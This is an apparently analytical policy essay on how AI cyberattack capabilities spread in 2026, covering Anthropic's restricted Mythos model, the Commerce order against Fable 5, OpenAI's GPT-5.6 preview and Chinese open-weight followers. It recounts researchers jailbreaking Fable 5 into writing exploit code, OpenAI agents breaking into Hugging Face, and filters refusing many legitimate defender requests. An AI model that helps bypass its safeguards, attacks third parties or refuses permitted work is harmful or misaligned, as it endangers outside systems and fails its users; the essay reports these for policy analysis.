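In late September the administration announced a second order and a voluntary accord with the industry. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the accord. In December they agreed to form internal safety-monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for technical controls by the end of January. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing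 their work.

These promises match the failures at OpenAI fairly well, but there is no good evidence that the incident prompted them. They also continue the voluntary approach the administration had chosen in June.

By early December Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, such as those against Hugging Face.

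The bill would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028, two years after the break-in. OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon.

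## How the window was used for cyberattack capabilities in 2026

Hacking is the first dangerous capability for which most of the window has passed in public view. In April 2026, Anthropic had a model that could build a sophisticated attack without human help, and gave about 50 organisations access to it. By the end of September, an open-weight model had strong abilities of the same kind. Congress passed no binding rules on frontier models during those months, so companies and officials improvised most of the response.

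| Date in 2026 | Days since the first announcement | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 0 | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and gives it to selected defenders |
| 9 June | 63 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public |
| 12 June | 66 | The Commerce Department restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdraws both |
| 1 July | 85 | Fable 5 returns |
| 9 July | 93 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public after a limited preview |
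| 14 August | 129 | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 |
| 4 November | 211 | Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro |

### Two months with selected defenders

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in the several weeks before announcing Mythos Preview, the company used the model to find thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in FFmpeg, a video program built into many other products, had gone undetected for 16 years, even though automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine.

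Anthropic decided not to sell the model to the public. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It also offered up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. The plan was to repair widely used software first, which also protects people outside the project. For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint that could later prove what it had known without helping an attacker.

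By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. It also predicted that many other AI companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards.

OpenAI was already close behind. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported on 7 May that GPT-5.5 had completed AISI's 32-step simulated break-in in two of ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos Preview. No earlier model had completed it. OpenAI favoured wider access, and in April it had argued that security tools should not be limited to governments and large organisations, according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing,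 OpenAI says* (2026).

Project Glasswing restricted only Anthropic's model, so keeping the capability scarce also depended on how well OpenAI guarded GPT-5.5.

### How large the jump was

An attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. Anthropic said Mythos Preview was a leap forward in both skills. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published on 11 June, found much better evidence for a leap in writing exploits than for one in finding flaws.

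Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (plausible range 3 to 13 months). On that trend, a model this good would have arrived in about November. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Many people had thought the two models were equal, partly because some testers had used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview and both models scored close to the maximum on several older tests.

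The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. At 21 large organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Glasswing had also paid for far more searching, so the increase does not by itself show that the AI doing the searching was better at finding flaws. AISLE, a security start-up, said that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

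The least impressive result came from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than earlier tools. This was an unusually hard test, since experts and other AI scanners had already checked the code many times.

Epoch AI thinks the practical gain in finding flaws probably came from fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter, both of which save people's time. A security executive at Cisco made a similar point in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). Another person quoted there said Mythos Preview needed less detailed instructions than earlier models. That may matter more for mass distributed harm than the best score an expert can get from the model, because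 more people could use the model.

The difference between finding flaws and writing exploits affects how much of the benefit can be attributed to the restriction. If older models could have found many of the same flaws, defenders could have started before April with models already on sale, and the money and attention largely made the difference. This supports the advocates of societal adaptation. The restriction mainly denied attackers skill at writing exploits. That skill is especially dangerous just after a software maker publishes a fix, because attackers can study the fix to learn what was wrong and attack anyone who has not installed it.

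### Fable 5 and the first federal order

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, and that it had not yet built them and knew of no other developer that had. It released Fable 5 to the public a week later. Fable 5 used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which went only to selected partners, but had additional automated filters to block dangerous requests about hacking. Anthropic had doubled the staff working on these safeguards in the month before the launch, and it set the filters to block many harmless requests too.

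The safeguards may well have been good enough. Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI considered them extraordinarily strong. But nobody outside the company had decided how strong they needed to be, so the public had no standard for judging such a quick change.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at such short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

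The Amazon researchers whose report prompted the order had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tried could write the same exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but if it is right, the order kept very little from attackers.

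The legal authority for the order was also doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two grounds Commerce gave. A 2018 law lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. But the order covered foreigners from every country, and the department had said in three earlier opinions that using software on a remote server was not an export.

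Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it is a stretch to say Anthropic has exported its technology when someone sends Fable a question and gets an answer, because that person never sees the model's weights or code. Commerce might reply that a rival can distil a model from Fable's answers. The essay casts doubt on that reply, because the rules do not treat compiled software as source code merely because a skilled person could reconstruct the source code from it.

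An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a group of trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he lifted the remaining controls. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also interrupted more ordinary programming work. The company also promised officials earlier access to new models, faster warnings about ways around its safeguards, and computing power for government research. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments.

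One useful result was that Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. The draft has four criteria: how much a jailbreak adds to what people can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would have scored low on at least the first of these. If officials and companies had agreed on such a scale before 9 June, they might have avoided the shutdown.

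### A warning and a request

While Fable 5 was offline, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint warning about AI and hacking. Stanciuc (2026), in *Five Eyes alliance warns frontier AI cyber threats are ‘months’ away*, quotes the agencies: "The timeline is not years, it is months." They expected models capable of serious cyber harm to be publicly available within months.

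Unlike AI companies, these agencies had no model to advertise, so their warning answers part of Gary Marcus's complaint that the alarm over Mythos was marketing. However, when the warning appeared on about 23 June, the American order still prevented defenders in the other four countries from using Mythos 5.

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The preview began on 26 June with about 20 partners. Officials approved them "customer by customer", according to a memo by OpenAI's Sam Altman quoted by Quartz (2026).

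The new model gave officials some reason for caution. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that Sol, the most capable version, was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploit writing while producing only about a third as much text. Sol could find flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not turn them into a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI agreed to the preview but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from defenders and other users.

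It is unclear how free OpenAI was to refuse. Tom's Hardware cites sources who said that Lutnick phoned Altman to warn him against releasing the model publicly without approval. OpenAI released it on 9 July, after CAISI had tested it. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a source described this as a green light from the administration, while a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted". The official pointed to the president's order of 2 June, which says that its provisions on frontier models do not authorise compulsory licensing. But OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's models off the market, which would make any company wary of refusing a request.

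The two interventions delayed public access to Fable 5 by 19 days and to GPT-5.6 by 13 days. Neither the administration nor the companies published a test that the next developer would have to pass. Officials privately admitted to Axios that a completely hands-off approach was untenable.

Other parts of the White House order of 2 June were more like preparation. The order directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies could coordinate the search for flaws, check what they found and distribute fixes. It also directed officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models were capable enough at hacking for a voluntary government review. This is a capability threshold, but companies cannot easily plan around it because it is secret,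 and the order does not require them to take part in the review.

A threshold that OpenAI had set for itself had a clearer effect. In early August the company said it was delaying its next model, Astra, after the model reached critical hacking ability in safety tests. A few days later OpenAI gave vetted defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.6, because frontier models had been refusing many of their legitimate requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

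### The defender's window

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in a blog post titled *The Defender's Window* that the incident gave a glimpse of what a typical attacker would be able to do in the coming months. OpenAI turned the idea of a defender's window into policy on 21 October with *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which defines it as a brief period in which AI gives defenders a "meaningful but potentially temporary advantage". The period ends when advanced hacking capabilities become widely available, so it is the last part of the overall window for setting standards.

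In its blueprint, OpenAI asks governments to require frontier developers, model hosting services, businesses that build products on the models, and users to secure the systems they control. It also wants governments to help modernise defences and strengthen the public institutions that test models before release, and to deal with problems that long predate AI, such as insecure software, weak login controls, and underfunded maintenance.

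The duty on hosting services matters most to the case for early standards, because it could still do some good after a capability had spread. OpenAI sells security tools and would gain from a rush to buy them, though it has also promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for local governments, infrastructure operators, community banks and others (OpenAI's Daybreak programme).

OpenAI's blueprint came late for a plan that depends on acting before capabilities spread. GLM-5.3 had already been out for weeks when OpenAI published the blueprint, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro two days later.

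### What the followers held back

In the 32-step simulated attack, Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, TechInformed reports. The later steps are longer and need more specialist knowledge, so the step counts probably understate the difference.

Distillation may help explain this. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on Fable 5's answers, and The Decoder notes that the hacking results fit the accusation. Fable 5's filters block most requests for exploits, so anyone copying its answers would get many examples of good programming but very few of hacking. If the accusation is true, the safeguards on a closed model also limited what a follower could learn from it, at least for a few months.

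Moonshot then also showed some restraint. It removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so the removal reduced the improvement by about a sixth. Moonshot published the weights 12 days after releasing the model.

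The company accepted a worse score even though buyers compare scores. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai had also delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights because of the risk from hacking. Both decisions are evidence against the assumption that Chinese open developers will publish anything as soon as they can. But the delays lasted days or weeks, and a skilled user could train Kimi K3.1 Pro on some of the missing material. Voluntary restraint made these models somewhat less dangerous but did not stop the capability from spreading.

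The score of 81 per cent does not show that Kimi K3.1 Pro equals Mythos Preview. AISI found with GLM-5.2 that a model can do well on short problems and still fall behind in a long attack. Scores near the top of a test can also obscure large differences between models, as they did in the early comparisons of Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5. Running both models under the same conditions on the simulated attack and on exploits for well-defended software would give better evidence.

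GLM-5.3 is therefore a better measure of the window, which lasted just under six months from the announcement of Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic had expected many rivals to reach Mythos Preview's level between December 2026 and June 2027. Only two or three companies have reached it, but the first did so well before December.

### What the months bought

Defenders used the time to find many flaws, but it is much less clear how many they fixed. Software makers had repaired the OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux flaws before Anthropic described them. Anthropic's partners had found 10,000 serious flaws by June. The company did not say how many had been fixed, but it said that checking, reporting and fixing flaws had become the bottleneck. Even if the partners had fixed three quarters of them in two months, which would have been very fast, attackers would still have had 2,500 serious flaws to look for.

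Access was also narrow compared with the need. By early June Anthropic had admitted or invited about 200 organisations, but it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. These numbers somewhat understate Glasswing's reach, because a single fix by Microsoft or the Linux developers can protect millions of machines, though only those whose owners install it. In October Anthropic replaced the small group of partners with three levels of access, for which qualifying security teams could apply.

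Hurried repairs can also do harm. In November 2026 a string of outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency. The Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, reported no evidence of a connection between them or of a cyberattack. But the US director of national intelligence attributed the agency's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. Testing each fix before installing it lowers the risk of breaking systems but gives attackers more time to use the flaw.

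On balance, the extra months were worth having. Defenders got a head start on securing the software most people depend on, and Fable 5 was released to the public with much stronger safeguards than Anthropic could have offered in April. Most of these gains came from Anthropic's decision to hold back its model and spend money on defence. No law required this, and a more hurried company could have sold Mythos Preview to everyone on 7 April without breaking any federal rule on AI.

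The case gives less support to improvised orders. The June controls left defenders without Mythos 5 for two weeks and led to a filter against a technique that apparently gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. A standard written in advance could have specified who tests a model, what counts as a serious failure, and how a developer gets permission to continue. It would not have stopped Z.ai or Moonshot, but it could have made the American part of the window more predictable and spared defenders the interruption.

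### Whether biology would go the same way

The approach worked as well as it did because a model that finds a software flaw can often help write the fix, and the software's maker can distribute it worldwide within a day. A model that helped someone design a dangerous virus might also suggest a vaccine, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and vaccinate the public.

Governments would therefore have to start preparing much earlier than Glasswing's partners, who could wait until they had Mythos Preview. Suppose new vaccine factories take two years to build, and an open-weight model matches a dangerous biological capability six months after a company builds the first model with it. Governments would have to start on the factories 18 months before that first model existed.

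Officials would also have less convincing evidence, because nobody can safely demonstrate a biological weapon the way an engineer can demonstrate an exploit. A government that waits for equally convincing evidence may wait until the window has closed.

On the other hand, restrictions should disrupt less legitimate work in biology, because filters would probably block far fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did in programming. California passed its law on screening DNA orders within months, so a legislature that started when a capability was first foreseen might pass a law before the capability spread.
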